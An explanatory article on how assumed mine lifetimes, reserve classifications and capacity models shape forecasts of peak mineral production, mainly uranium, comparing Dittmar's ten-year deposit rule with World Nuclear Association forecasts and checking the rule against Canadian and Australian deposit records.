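# How assumed mine lifetimes drive forecasts of peak mineral production, and how such forecasts compare with the record

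## What a mine-supply forecast is built from

*The End of Cheap Uranium* (Dittmar, 2011) predicted that world uranium mining would peak around 2015, because it assumed that a deposit sustains full output for about ten years. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, assumed at least twenty years per mine in its 2009 forecast and put the peak around 2025.

Both are mine-supply forecasts, which estimate how much of a mineral the mines of a country, or of the world, will produce each year. Utilities that buy fuel years ahead rely on them, as do companies deciding whether to open a mine. Many give a date for peak production, the highest yearly output that a mine, a country or the world reaches before a lasting decline. Dittmar and the Association looked at much the same mines, and Dittmar named the assumed mine lifetime as the main difference between the two forecasts. One assumption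 can change a forecast that much because of how forecasters combine the parts.

### Mines, dates and rates

A forecaster starts with how much each operating mine produces and how much ore it has left. Projecting the output of these mines, with no new ones and no unplanned extensions, gives the existing-mines curve, which always ends in decline because every mine eventually closes. The forecaster then adds planned mines, each with a start date and an intended yearly output.

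Mines often start production later than planned. Dittmar counted seven larger uranium mines planned outside the leading producers, and their owners had already delayed them by several years. Severe flooding during construction put Cigar Lake, a deep and very rich deposit in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, almost ten years behind schedule.

A new mine takes time to reach full output, a period called the ramp-up. At McArthur River, also in Saskatchewan, construction began in 1997, production started in 1999, and output reached the design rate of 7,200 tonnes of uranium metal (tU) a year in November 2000. A mine then holds a roughly steady rate, its plateau output, until the ore thins out and production declines. Forecasters usually take the plateau from company plans. Dittmar thought these plans generous because past mines had mostly produced less than their owners intended.

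Mine life is the number of years during which a mine produces. The term can refer to one deposit or to a whole mining centre, where a single mill treats ore from several deposits in turn. The Rabbit Lake centre in Saskatchewan produced from 1975 to 2010 and beyond, but its operators exhausted the first deposit in nine years and the next in six. Its mine life could therefore be given as nine years or 35, depending on whether the term refers to the first deposit or the whole centre.

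The last component of a forecast is an allowance for losses. Miners leave some ore behind, mix some waste rock into the rest, and fail to extract all the metal in the mill. For countries where uranium mining had ended, Dittmar compared the original deposit estimates with actual production and put the usual yield at 50–70% of the estimate. Only part of that shortfall comes from losses in mining and milling, because mines also close with ore still in the ground when prices fall or governments withdraw support.

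In symbols, world output in year t is

Q(t) = Σ qᵢ · fᵢ(t − sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the start date of mine i, qᵢ is its plateau output, and fᵢ is a profile that climbs from 0 to 1 during ramp-up, stays at 1 and then sinks back to 0. A mine cannot produce more than its recoverable mineral. If one ignores ramp-up and run-down, this gives a simple constraint:

plateau output × mine life ≈ recoverable mineral

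A forecaster can choose any two of a deposit's tonnage, yearly output and life, and the third follows. Mining companies fix the tonnage and yearly output and calculate the life from them. Dittmar instead fixed the life at ten years and multiplied that by the plateau's yearly output to get the tonnage.

### From inferred resource to proved reserve

The tonnage comes mostly from figures that companies publish under reporting codes. Most of these codes follow the *International Reporting Template* (2024) of the Committee for Mineral Reserves International Reporting Standards (CRIRSCO), which brings together the national bodies that write the codes. The template requires a "Competent Person", a professional with at least five years of relevant experience, to prepare or supervise every estimate and consent to its publication.

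Suppose a company finds a new ore body and drills a few widely spaced holes. If the results show reasonable prospects of economic extraction, which CRIRSCO explains as "more likely than not", the company may report a mineral resource. With so few holes, it can report only an inferred resource, because the evidence suggests that the ore continues from one hole to the next but does not demonstrate it.

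The company drills more holes between the old ones. When a geologist can confidently assume from the data that the ore continues between sampling points, the material becomes an indicated resource, and engineers can start to plan a mine around it. If still closer drilling confirms that the ore is continuous, the material becomes a measured resource, and any remaining error in tonnage or grade should be too small to change whether the mine is profitable.

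Drilling alone can establish a resource but not a reserve. To declare a reserve, the company needs an engineering and financial study, at pre-feasibility level or higher, with a mine plan that is technically achievable and earns an acceptable return. The study must cover mining and processing methods, metallurgy, infrastructure, costs, markets, law, regulation, and environmental and social conditions, which CRIRSCO calls modifying factors. An indicated resource that passes becomes a probable reserve. A measured resource that passes becomes a proved reserve, or a probable one if some modifying factor is still in doubt. An inferred resource cannot become a reserve until further drilling has moved it up a class.

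Whether rock counts as ore depends largely on price and cost. At Sierra Gorda, a large open-pit copper mine in northern Chile, the owners treat rock as ore if the metal in it, valued at long-term price forecasts, brings in more than the cost of mining, processing and shipping it. A different price forecast would change the amount of ore even with no new drilling. Metallurgy also matters because the plant can extract only part of the metal, on average 83% of the copper and 47% of the gold.

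A company may declare a reserve before it has all its permits, as long as it can reasonably expect to get them. Treating total reserves as future output therefore means assuming that the remaining permits will be granted, which does not always happen. The Jabiluka uranium deposit, in or near Australia's Kakadu National Park, was on hold when Dittmar wrote, and he thought its opponents would probably block mining for decades.

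If a new study finds that part of a reserve is no longer profitable to mine, the company must move it back to the resource category. CRIRSCO makes an exception for price swings that the company expects to be short, but a long price slump still shrinks reserves, even though the rock has not changed.

A reserve figure already allows for ore lost and waste mixed in during mining. But it is usually measured where ore arrives at the processing plant, so the forecaster still has to subtract losses inside the plant.

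### The codes, and the Red Book's grid

National bodies adapt the template, which is not itself binding, and stock exchanges or securities regulators then make the adapted versions binding. CRIRSCO's *Terms of Reference* (2017) listed ten members, including Australasia, Russia, South Africa, the United States and the two largest uranium producers, Kazakhstan and Canada.

Listed companies in Australia and New Zealand must follow the JORC Code, named after the Joint Ore Reserves Committee that writes it. The current version dates from 2012. In its March update, JORC (2026) described a provisional 2026 code that was about to enter final review, with a stock-exchange consultation and a transition period to follow. Canada's equivalent is a securities rule, National Instrument 43-101, which takes its definitions from the Canadian Institute of Mining, Metallurgy and Petroleum (CIM). The Canadian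 Securities Administrators proposed a new rule in *Proposed Repeal and Replacement of National Instrument 43-101* (2025), and the British Columbia commission's timetable, in BCSC (2025), put final publication in 2026 or 2027. Until then companies must follow the present rule, according to CIM's *Understanding NI 43-101*.

As part of the Canadian revision, CIM's *Public Comment Period Open* (2025) proposed adding "life of mine plan" to the institute's defined terms, which date from 2014. CIM (2026) opened another round of comments on revised definitions on 30 October.

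The United States has its own rule, S-K 1300, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2018 and applied to financial years from 2021. Its classes closely match CRIRSCO's, but it requires companies to report resources exclusive of reserves. CRIRSCO's template lets companies include or exclude reserves, provided they say which they have done. Anyone adding up company figures needs to check which method each company used. At Sierra Gorda, the same 56 million tonnes of stockpiled ore appears in both the reserve and resource tables, so adding the two tables together would count it twice.

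The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates reserves for whole countries, using a grid that it and the US Bureau of Mines published in 1980. The grid classifies minerals by geological assurance and economic viability. It includes a box for "inferred reserves", a combination that CRIRSCO forbids. The United Nations framework has no class called "reserve". It gives each project three scores, one for economic, social and environmental viability, one for technical readiness, and one for confidence in the quantities. CRIRSCO (2026) maintains a guide for translating between this framework and its own template.

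The most important figures for uranium come from the Red Book, a report that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency issue every two years. The latest edition, the thirtieth, is the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Uranium 2024* (2025), which covers 62 countries. Governments supply most of the data by questionnaire. For the previous edition, *Uranium 2022* (2023), 36 countries sent official figures and staff at the two agencies wrote 18 more national reports.

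The Red Book sorts known uranium by geological certainty into reasonably assured resources, which correspond roughly to measured and indicated resources combined, and inferred resources, which are less certain. It also sorts both classes by production cost, into bands with ceilings of $40, $80, $130 and $260 per kilogram of uranium. Each band includes the lower-cost ones. At the start of 2023, the two classes totalled 5.93 million tU worldwide at up to $130 and 7.94 million tU at up to $260, so using the higher ceiling increases the total by about a third. The Red Book also gives production capability, which is the output that governments say their mines could reach rather than their actual output.

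A tonne in the Red Book need not have a mine plan, an investor or a permit behind it.

| Scheme | Main use | How it sorts material | Can inferred material be a reserve? | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIRSCO template | Model for national codes | Geological confidence, then modifying factors | No | 2024 |
| JORC Code | Listed companies in Australia and New Zealand | As CRIRSCO | No | 2012; successor in review |
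| NI 43-101 | Companies reporting in Canada | As CRIRSCO, with CIM definitions | No | CIM definitions of 2014; replacement proposed 2025 |
| S-K 1300 | Companies reporting in the United States | Close to CRIRSCO | No | Adopted 2018 |
| USGS grid | National and world totals | Geological assurance and economic viability | Yes, as "inferred reserves" | 1980 |
| UN framework | Comparing projects across countries and energy sources | Viability, technical readiness, confidence | No class called "reserve" | 2019 |
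| Red Book | National uranium totals | Geological certainty and production cost | No class called "reserve" | 2024 edition, published 2025 |

### Where a published mine life comes from

A hypothetical uranium mine has reserves of 80,000 tU, inferred resources of another 50,000 tU and a planned plateau output of 7,000 tU a year. Dividing reserves by output gives a lifetime of 80,000 ÷ 7,000, or about 11 years. Including the inferred resources gives the same ore body a lifetime of 130,000 ÷ 7,000, or about 19 years.

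The numbers are close to those Dittmar found for Cigar Lake in 2011: reserves of about 80,000 tonnes, inferred resources of 52,000 tonnes and planned output of 7,000 tonnes a year. His ten-year rule gave about 70,000 tonnes of extractable uranium. He took the match with the reserves as support for the rule, and predicted that the mine would stop about ten years after reaching its plateau. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a company sizes its plant to work through the reserves in about eleven years, ten years of planned output will always be close to the reserves. The comparison also doesn't show what will happen to the 52,000 tonnes of inferred resources.

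The invented mine would probably last between 11 and 19 years. CRIRSCO says it is reasonable to expect that most inferred material would be upgraded to indicated with more drilling, but warns against assuming that it always will be. The upgraded material would still have to pass the economic tests. If half of the 50,000 tU became reserves, the mine would last 15 years at its plateau rate.

Ramp-up and run-down lengthen the mine's life. If the mine takes three years to reach its full rate, producing a quarter, a half and three quarters of that rate in successive years, and winds down the same way, those six years use up 21,000 tU. The remaining 59,000 tU of reserves last about eight and a half years at full rate, so the mine produces for more than 14 years in all, compared with 11 by simple division. If the mill lost a tenth of the uranium, the mine's life would be about a year shorter. A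 mine that produces less than planned lasts longer. At 5,000 tU a year instead of 7,000, simple division gives 16 years instead of 11.

Companies nonetheless publish the simple figure, or something near it, largely because the reporting rules make a mine life based on reserves alone easier to defend. A company may include inferred resources in its life-of-mine plan, but the plan must be profitable without them before it can support a declaration of reserves. If the inferred share is material, the company must also show the results with and without it. Exchanges enforce the same distinction. Lawyers at HWL Ebsworth advised in *ASX Tightens Disclosure Expectations for Listed Mining Companies* (ACB News, 2025) that the Australian exchange would probably challenge any production target that relies heavily on inferred resources.

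Ore reserves at the Sierra Gorda mine rose by 61% in a recent estimate, but the reserve life rose by only a little over a third. South32, which owns 45% of the mine, reported the new estimate in *61% Increase in Sierra Gorda Ore Reserve Estimate*, a company announcement of August 2026. It followed a programme of 200 holes and about 85,000 metres of drilling between 2023 and 2025. Reserves rose to 1,100 million tonnes of ore, and the reserve life increased from roughly 14 years to 19, extending it to 2045.

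Most of the gap comes from a higher planned production rate. In July the owners had approved a fourth grinding line, which they expect to raise copper output by about 30% from 2031. At the old rate, the larger reserve would have lasted about 22 or 23 years. A forecaster who had copied the earlier closing date of about 2040 would have been wrong about both the life of the mine and its yearly output. The 2045 date may also change, because South32 separately lists another 466 million tonnes of inferred ore, enough for perhaps seven or eight years at the expanded rate if all of it proved mineable.

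The owners had not drilled that ore sooner because they would have had to pay for the drilling right away, while the ore it proves may not reach the mill for a decade or more. In the invented mine, the first tonne from today's inferred resources would come up in about the twelfth year. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a dollar earned then is worth about 40 cents today. Putting off the drilling by eight years cuts its cost in today's money by nearly half, and the company loses nothing by waiting as long as the results arrive in time to plan the next stage. At an underground mine, waiting may also make the drilling itself cheaper, because miners can drill shorter holes once their tunnels are closer to the ore.

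World Nuclear Association's *Supply of Uranium* extends this argument from single mines to whole industries. If firms look for ore only when they expect to profit from it fairly soon, the world should never have more than a few decades' supply of any mineral in reserve. The Association has an interest in uranium looking plentiful, but the reasoning does not depend on that. The Association also concedes that exploration often overshoots, because high prices attract speculative companies and one discovery in a new district tends to lead to several more. Companies also differ in how far ahead they drill, so they can publish different lifetimes for two mines with equal amounts of ore in the ground.

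### Reserves divided by production

The same division is common for whole countries and for the world. Dividing reserves by one year's output gives the reserves-to-production ratio, in years. The Association makes a similar calculation for uranium when it divides 5.9 million tU by the roughly 67,000 tU that the world's reactors need each year and gets "about 90 years". Strictly, this is a ratio of resources to demand. The Association calls the 5.9 million tonnes "measured resources", although the Red Book total behind the figure includes inferred material.

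Such a ratio shows how long the present stock would last at the present rate of use. It does not give the life of any particular mine, because it averages over mines that will close next year, mines that will run for decades and deposits that no one has begun to develop. For example, a country might have two mines, the invented one with 80,000 tU of reserves and output of 7,000 tU a year, and another with 20,000 tU of reserves and output of 5,000 tU a year. The ratio is 100,000 ÷ 12,000, or a little over eight years. But the smaller mine runs out after four years, which cuts annual output from 12,000 to 7,000 tU, and the larger mine lasts a little over eleven years, so neither closes in year eight.

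If the country also has a third deposit, with 100,000 tU of reserves and no mine, the ratio doubles to nearly 17 years. If nobody develops the deposit, output follows the same path as before. If a company opens it in year six at 10,000 tU a year, national output rises to 17,000 tU and the peak is later and higher. Today's ratio is the same in both cases, so a forecaster cannot tell from it when the peak will come.

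The ratio can also rise because output collapses. American mines produced 16,800 tonnes of uranium in 1981 and about 1,700 tonnes in 2010. Dittmar cites reasonably assured resources of 472,100 tonnes for the United States, which would last about 280 years at the 2010 rate but 28 years at the 1981 rate. Dittmar took this contrast as a sign that the resource estimate was unrealistic, which raises the separate question of whether resource totals predict output.

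Copper's ratio of reserves to annual production was the same in 1994 as in the 1970s. According to the Association, world reserves in the 1970s equalled 30 years of production at 6.4 million tonnes a year, and some analysts doubted that they could supply the telephone networks expected by 2000. By 1994 production had roughly doubled to 12 million tonnes a year, and reserves again equalled 30 years of production. On those figures, reserves had grown from about 190 to 360 million tonnes despite two decades of mining. Anyone who treated the 1970s ratio as a countdown would have expected copper to run out in the early 2000s.

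## How an assumed mine life changes the date and height of a peak

A small model of when mines open and close is enough to show the effect of an assumed mine life. Suppose that companies open new mines every year for T years and then stop. Each year's new mines form a group with a combined capacity of c thousand tonnes (kt) a year, and every mine produces at a constant rate for L years. Until the last mine closes, output in year t is

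Q(t) = c × [min(t, T) − max(t − L, 0)]

The first term in the brackets is the number of groups that have opened, and the second is the number that have closed. Output rises until year min(L, T), stays at its maximum of c × min(L, T) until year max(L, T), then declines, reaching zero in year T + L.

Working forecasts also add up mines, but with more realistic profiles. Nickless, Bloodworth and colleagues (2014), in *Resourcing Future Generations White Paper*, used a supply-and-demand model called GeRS-DeMo to build each region's supply from idealised mines. *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK* (2014) adds up oil fields, because their sum can produce irregular national curves that are hard to get from the national total alone.

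### The same capacity, or the same metal

Suppose companies open mines with 3 kt of annual capacity each year for 15 years. If each mine lasts ten years, output climbs to 30 kt in year 10. It stays there through year 15 because as much capacity closes as opens each year. No mines open after that, so output falls by 3 kt a year and reaches zero in year 25.

If the same mines last 20 years, none closes before the openings stop, so output climbs to 45 kt in year 15, stays there until year 20 and reaches zero in year 35. The peak is 50% higher than in the first case and the decline starts five years later, but the industry also mines 900 kt of metal in total instead of 450 kt. The extra 450 kt comes from the forecaster increasing L without changing c, not from new discoveries.

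The alternative is to hold each group's recoverable metal fixed at the 30 kt of the ten-year case. Spread over 20 years, that is 1.5 kt a year per group. Maximum output is then 22.5 kt a year, lower than with ten-year mines, and the decline still starts in year 20.

| | Ten-year mines | 20-year mines, same capacity | 20-year mines, same metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity opened each year | 3 kt a year | 3 kt a year | 1.5 kt a year |
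| Recoverable metal per group | 30 kt | 60 kt | 30 kt |
| Highest output | 30 kt | 45 kt | 22.5 kt |
| Years at highest output | 10 to 15 | 15 to 20 | 15 to 20 |
| Output reaches zero | Year 25 | Year 35 | Year 35 |

A longer mine life therefore delays the decline in both cases, but it raises the peak only if the mines also contain more metal. In this example, 20-year mines would exceed the 30 kt peak only if each group contained more than 40 kt, a third more than before.

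A longer mine life always postpones the last closure, but it postpones the start of the decline only when mines outlast the period of openings. With either five-year or ten-year mines, output would start to decline in year 15, because that is when companies stop opening new ones. For short-lived mines, the date of the peak depends mostly on how long companies keep opening them.

The two uranium forecasts look like the fixed-capacity case. Dittmar predicted a peak of about 58 kt, while the Association's 2009 forecast reached 85 kt ten years later. Linear interpolation between the five-yearly figures that Dittmar lists for each forecast gives total production from 2010 to 2030 of about 1,080 kt in his and about 1,480 kt in the Association's. The longer lifetimes, together with any smaller differences between the forecasts, added about 400 kt, so the forecasts also disagreed about how much uranium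 the mines could recover.

Real mines usually fall between the two cases. When a company finds more ore, it may run the mine longer, build a bigger plant, or do both, as the owners of Sierra Gorda did. Mines usually do some of each, following Taylor's rule, an empirical relation in which capacity grows more slowly than ore tonnage. A forecaster who lengthens a mine's life should therefore either state where the extra ore comes from or lower the mine's yearly output.

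### Replacing the mines that close

To hold output steady, an industry has to replace the capacity it loses as mines close. If mines last L years and their ages are evenly spread, a fraction 1/L of capacity closes each year. An industry producing 60 kt a year therefore loses 6 kt of capacity a year if mines last ten years, and 3 kt if they last 20. The uranium industry is about that size. It produced 61,924 tU in 2024, according to the 2026 Red Book, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026). It would need another mine the size of Cigar Lake, planned at 7 kt a year, every 14 months if mines last ten years, and every 28 months if they last 20.

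With either mine life, the new mines opened each year must contain 60 kt of recoverable metal, because the industry mines that much annually. If the life is shorter, the industry must build more plant to mine the same amount of metal.

Growth increases the capacity that must open each year. In the middle scenario of World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Fuel Report 2025* (2025), reactor requirements rise from about 69 kt in 2025 to just over 150 kt in 2040, or roughly 5% a year. In an industry that has long grown at a steady rate g, with mines that last L years, yearly openings as a share of output are g / (1 − e^(−gL)). At 5% growth, the 60 kt industry would have to open about 7.6 kt of capacity a year with ten-year mines and 4.7 kt with 20-year mines. The gap is narrower than without growth because most mines in a growing industry are young and fewer are due to close.

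Long development times mean that companies must have many replacement mines under way at once. Malcolm Critchley, who co-chaired the group that drafted the Association's report, said at its launch that the group had raised the expected development time from 8–15 years to 10–20. "We need new supply just to pretty much stay where we are," he added, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Investment decisions needed to avoid fuel cycle supply gaps*. If development takes 15 years and mines last ten, an industry with a steady output of 60 kt a year needs 90 kt of yearly capacity in development at any time. If mines last 20 years, it needs 45 kt. At the start of 2021 the Nuclear Energy Agency listed about 77 kt of planned and prospective capacity, which would leave room for growth with 20-year mines but would be too little with ten-year mines, even if companies built every mine on the list.

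These figures also depend on whether mine life refers to a deposit or a whole centre. Suppose that each centre mines two deposits in turn, for ten years each. Deposits with a combined capacity of 6 kt a year run out every year, but half of that capacity is at first deposits, whose successors feed the same mill, so new centres need to replace only the other 3 kt. A forecast with ten-year deposits would then give the same output as one with 20-year centres, provided it included the second deposits. Without them, it would wrongly show a centre closing when its first deposit ran out.

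### Why existing-mines curves fall

With no new mines to offset closures, the existing-mines curve of an industry with evenly spread mine ages follows

Q(t) = Q(0) × (1 − t/L)

If mines last ten years, half of today's output is gone after five years and all of it after ten; with 20-year mines, these losses take twice as long. A curve of output from existing mines would fall in any industry, however much ore remained undeveloped. Its highest point is usually close to the date of the forecast, so the curve alone cannot show when production will peak.

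Real curves start flatter or steeper depending on the ages of the mines. Closures also cluster in time. For example, Ranger in Australia stopped mining uranium in January 2021, and Cominak in Niger stopped at the end of March that year.

The World Nuclear Association expects output from today's uranium mines to halve between 2030 and 2040 (Dalton, 2025, *Nuclear Renaissance Could Create Shortage Of Uranium Supply, Says WNA*). If mine ages were evenly spread in 2025 and each mine lasted 25 years, output would also halve over that decade, from 80% of its 2025 level to 40%. If each mine lasted 20 years, output would fall by two thirds. The International Atomic Energy Agency forecasts a drop of at least 50% by 2040 (Times of Oman, 2026, *Global nuclear expansion faces uranium supply challenge as existing mines decline*).

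The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2021 projection falls much more slowly. The production capability of existing, idled and committed centres drops 29%, from 69,675 tU in 2025 to 49,475 tU in 2040. On the even-age formula, that would mean mines lasting about 50 years. But the agency counted idled mines as available, included some that had not yet opened, and let all of them draw on inferred resources. Niger's capability even rises in this projection, from 1,700 to 7,400 tU. When planned and prospective mines are added, total capability climbs from 83,105 tU in 2025 to 107,850 tU in 2030, then slips to 98,250 tU by 2040. Only the projection that includes these additional mines has a peak after 2025.

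News reports often give the share of demand that existing mines will cover. When demand is growing, this share falls faster than the mines' output. oEnergetice.cz's *World Nuclear Association warns of uranium shortage as leading producers report declines* gives 91% for 2025 and 40% for 2035 in the Association's middle scenario. If demand grows at a steady rate towards the 2040 figure, it reaches about 116 kt in 2035. Existing mines would then produce about 46 kt, compared with 63 kt in 2025, a fall of roughly a quarter. Demand growth accounts for the rest of the drop in their share.

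Forecasters also tend to raise their curves for existing mines when they redraw them, because owners expand mines and extend their lives. World Nuclear News reported that the recent growth in uranium output came mainly from restarts of idled mines and expansions at working ones. For copper, the International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that mines and projects then in the pipeline would fall about 30% short of requirements in 2035. A year later it put the shortfall at about 25%, according to *Acid test*, an article on the trade site mining.com. *Copper supply gap*, an opinion piece on the same site, attributes the improvement almost entirely to expansions and life extensions at existing mines, such as Highland Valley in Canada and Antamina in Peru.

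### Ramp-up, late starts and uneven lifetimes

The model so far leaves out ramp-up and run-down, which Nickless and colleagues set at four years each for their idealised mines. If the ten-year mines follow that pattern and still produce 30 kt per group, they spend six years at the full rate and last 14 years in all. Total output still peaks at 30 kt and starts to fall after year 15, but it reaches the maximum in year 14 instead of year 10. For the 20-year mines with the same capacity, the 45 kt peak comes in year 19 instead of year 15. In both cases, output stays at its maximum for one year instead of five.

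The start of the decline also becomes harder to see. In the first year after the peak, output falls by about 0.4 kt, compared with 3 kt in the simple model. A forecaster would probably need several years of data to tell the decline from an ordinary bad year.

The height of the peak also depends on whether a stated lifetime includes the ramp-up. If the ten years run from first production to last, including four years of build-up and four of run-down, each group yields only 18 kt of metal, and the peak drops from 30 kt to 18 kt.

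Late starts change the curve as well. Dittmar counted seven delayed mines and gave planned starting dates for three: Imouraren in Niger in 2012, Husab in Namibia in 2013 and Elkon in Russia in 2015. Husab first produced in 2016. At the start of 2021, the Nuclear Energy Agency listed a starting date of 2040 for Elkon and none for Imouraren. Of the 44 planned and prospective mines on the agency's list, 30 had no starting year, and these made up over three quarters of the listed capacity. Anyone who turns that list into a yearly forecast has to supply most of the starting dates.

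If every new mine in the model starts three years late, the whole curve moves three years later and keeps its height. An industry that already has old mines temporarily loses output, because those mines still close on schedule. If all new projects in the steady 60 kt industry with ten-year mines are delayed by three years, output falls to 42 kt by year 3, stays there until the last of the old mines closes in year 10, and returns to 60 kt in year 13. With 20-year mines, output falls only to 51 kt but doesn't recover fully until year 23. For years this would look like decline after a peak, although the delay hadn't reduced the amount of metal in the ground.

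Delays that vary from mine to mine spread out the openings. If the model's 45 kt of new capacity takes 20 years to open instead of 15, ten-year mines peak at 22.5 kt instead of 30 kt because fewer of them operate at the same time, and their decline starts in year 20. The 20-year mines still reach 45 kt, but not until year 20, when the oldest begin to close.

Restarts and expansions can also run late. In 2026 the trade publication Mining Technology attributed weak output at McArthur River and its Key Lake mill to schedule delays, slow ground freezing, a shortage of skilled workers and late commissioning of new equipment.

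Using one average life for all mines can also make the peak too high and too late, because it ignores the spread of lifetimes around the average. Suppose that half the capacity in the model lasts ten years and half lasts 30. The average is still 20 years, and with 3 kt of capacity opening each year the total metal is 900 kt, the same as when every mine lasts 20 years. But output now peaks at 37.5 kt instead of 45 kt, and it starts falling in year 15 instead of year 20. Short-lived mines start closing before companies have opened the last new mines, and the extra years of the long-lived mines come too late to add to the peak.

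The Nuclear Energy Agency's list of idled uranium mines shows how wide the spread can be. For 12 of them the agency gave both a yearly capacity and the recoverable resources left at the start of 2021. Dividing one by the other gives remaining lives of about four years at Rabbit Lake and at Nichols Ranch in the United States, 16 at McArthur River and 30 at Honeymoon in Australia. Together they come to about 11.7 years. Suppose that all 12 had restarted on the same day at full capacity, with no ramp-up and no new ore:

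| Years after restart | Output if each mine has its own life | Output if all last 11.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.7 kt | 28.7 kt |
| 5 | 21.5 kt | 28.7 kt |
| 10 | 16.5 kt | 28.7 kt |
| 15 | 12.4 kt | 0 |
| 20 | 0.8 kt | 0 |

In the last column, output stays level and then suddenly ends, as a reserves-to-production ratio implies. Nickless and colleagues called this pattern unrealistic. With a separate lifetime for each mine, the decline begins after four years and lasts another 26. McArthur River supplies more than three quarters of the remaining output in year 15 and closes a year later. A five-year error in its life would move a drop of 9.6 kt by five years, while the same error at Nichols Ranch would move a drop of less than 1 kt.

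## The short-life view: about ten years per deposit

Dittmar's forecast uses the rule that a uranium deposit holds its plateau output for 10 ± 2 years and that miners can extract about ten times one year's plateau output from it. The rule applies to single deposits, and Dittmar accepted that a whole centre such as Rabbit Lake can run for decades.

If the rule holds, a forecaster can estimate a new mine's total tonnage and closing date from its planned output alone, which companies announce years before the mine opens. The forecaster can ignore national resource totals, which Dittmar distrusted.

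### Why companies might plan for ten years

Dittmar assumed that mining companies know their deposits better than outsiders do, partly from data they keep secret, and that they design their mines to minimise costs. If so, a mine's planned output shows how much uranium the company really expects to get. According to a later account, a book extract reprinted in Bardi's *Peak Uranium* (2017), companies plan for a deposit to last about ten years because the expensive equipment they buy to mine it lasts roughly that long. By then the cheapest ore has gone and some of the equipment needs replacing, so profits fall and the company eventually closes the mine.

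Discounting gives a more general argument, which Dittmar did not make. Suppose that a deposit contains R tonnes and a company mines q tonnes a year for L = R/q years. Each tonne earns an operating margin m, each tonne of yearly capacity costs k to build, and the discount rate is r. The deposit is worth

V = q × [m(1 − e^(−rL))/r − k]

A higher q brings the income forward but requires a bigger plant. The value is highest when

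1 − (1 + rL)e^(−rL) = rk/m

R does not appear in this condition, so the best mine life is the same for small and large deposits, as Dittmar's rule requires. But the condition does not set that life at ten years. At a discount rate of 8%, ten years is best if the plant costs about 2.4 years of operating margin at full output, and 20 years is best if it costs about six years of margin. If the margin halves in the first case, the best life rises from ten years to about 16 or 17. The condition also assumes that a plant's cost rises in proportion to its capacity. Under Taylor's rule, by contrast, larger deposits last longer.

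### The fit to Canadian and Australian deposits

Dittmar tested the rule on deposits in Saskatchewan and Australia, where the records were better than elsewhere. The table gives his figures in kt of uranium. The last column is the uranium mined divided by the plateau output, or the equivalent number of years at full output.

| Deposit | Mined by 2010 | Plateau output per year | Ten times plateau | Years at full output |
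|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit Lake, main | 15.8 | 1.4 | 14 ± 3 | 11.3 |
| Collins Bay B | 11.3 | 1.9 | 19 ± 4 | 5.9 |
| Eagle Point | 24.9 | 2.5–3 | 27.5 ± 6 | 9.1 |
| Cluff Lake, two periods | 24.4 | 1, then 1.4 | 24 ± 5 | 10.2 |
| Key Lake (2) | 42 | 5.4 | 54 ± 11 | 7.8 |
| McClean Lake | 19.2 | 2.35 | 23.5 ± 5 | 8.2 |
| McArthur River, Zone 2 | 73.6 | 7.2 | 72 ± 14 | 10.2 |
| Ranger No. 1 | 36.9 | 2.8 | 28 ± 6 | 13.2 |
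| Ranger No. 3 | 55 | 3.8–4.8 | 48 ± 10 | 11.5 |
| Beverley | 6.5 | 0.9 | 9 ± 2 | 7.2 |
| Total of the ten rows | 310 | | 319 ± 24 | 9.7 |
| Left out: Collins Bay A and D | 8.6 | 2.7 | 26 ± 6 | 3.2 |
| Left out: Key Lake (1) | 32 | 6.4 | 64 ± 13 | 5.0 |
| Left out: Olympic Dam | 50 | 1, then 3 | 40 ± 8 | 12.5 |

Miners had extracted 310 kt from the deposits in the ten rows that Dittmar counted, and the rule predicted 319 ± 24 kt. He called this "amazing agreement". The prediction is closer for the total than for most of the individual rows because errors cancel. For example, the rule predicts 12 kt too much for Key Lake (2) and about 9 kt too little for Ranger No. 1. The actual figure falls within the stated error in six of the ten rows, about as many as expected if the stated errors are standard deviations. Dittmar guessed the ± 2 years from the slow years at the start and end of mining,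 and it is close to the standard deviation of the values in the last column, which is about 2.2 years.

For four rows (Rabbit Lake, Collins Bay B, Eagle Point and Cluff Lake), Dittmar used average yearly output as the plateau. Ten times the average matches the total only if mining took about ten years, so these rows test the lifetime but provide no separate test of tonnage. Some of the other deposits were still producing in 2010, so their totals were not final.

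The error estimate of 24 kt for the total is correct only if the errors in the ten rows are independent. A change in prices or mining methods could shift all the lifetimes together. For example, if every deposit lasted 12 years at full output instead of ten, the prediction would be too low by about 64 kt.

Dittmar left out Collins Bay A and D and Key Lake (1) because he considered them minor compared with the main deposits nearby. He thought the operators had probably mined them quickly to bridge the gap between larger ones. That is plausible for Collins Bay, but Key Lake (1) yielded 32 kt, a larger amount than in six of the ten rows he kept. He left out Olympic Dam because it is a huge, very low-grade deposit that also produces copper, and he wanted more details first. With all three included, the rule predicts 449 ± 29 kt, about 12% more than the 400 kt miners had extracted. The average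 life also drops to just under nine years, so the omissions did not make deposits look shorter-lived.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as one deposit. Cluff Lake produced for 23 years, which Dittmar split into two periods of about ten years each. At McArthur River, the operator Cameco planned to keep mining Zone 2 at 4.5 kt a year until 2016. That would add about 27 kt, for a total of roughly 100 kt, well above the 72 ± 14 kt in the table. Dittmar treated the next section of the zone, Panel 5, as in effect a new deposit, and he compared the deeper levels of Olympic Dam to a series of deposits. If a long-lived ore body can count as several short-lived ones, it is hard to find a deposit that contradicts the ten-year rule.

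### From the rule to a world forecast

For Cigar Lake, Dittmar started from Cameco's schedule, with first production at the end of 2013 and the full 7 kt a year by about 2017. With the rule's 70 ± 14 kt for the deposit, the plateau would end around 2027. Including Cigar Lake and a smaller project called Midwest, he forecast that Canadian output could reach at most 11 kt a year until 2027 and would then fall to 3 kt or less by 2030. The forecast excludes Cigar Lake's 52 kt of inferred resources. If all of these proved mineable, the mine could run at full rate for another seven years, and Canada would produce about 10 kt in 2030 instead of 3.

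Dittmar did not use the rule for McArthur River, because Cameco had published a plan for each zone. Under the plan, output would stay near 7.2 kt a year until 2017 and then at about 4.5 kt a year until 2030. Dittmar expected lower output, since the uranium content of the ore would have to rise from about 15% to more than 29%, and much of the ore would come from poorly understood parts of the deposit.

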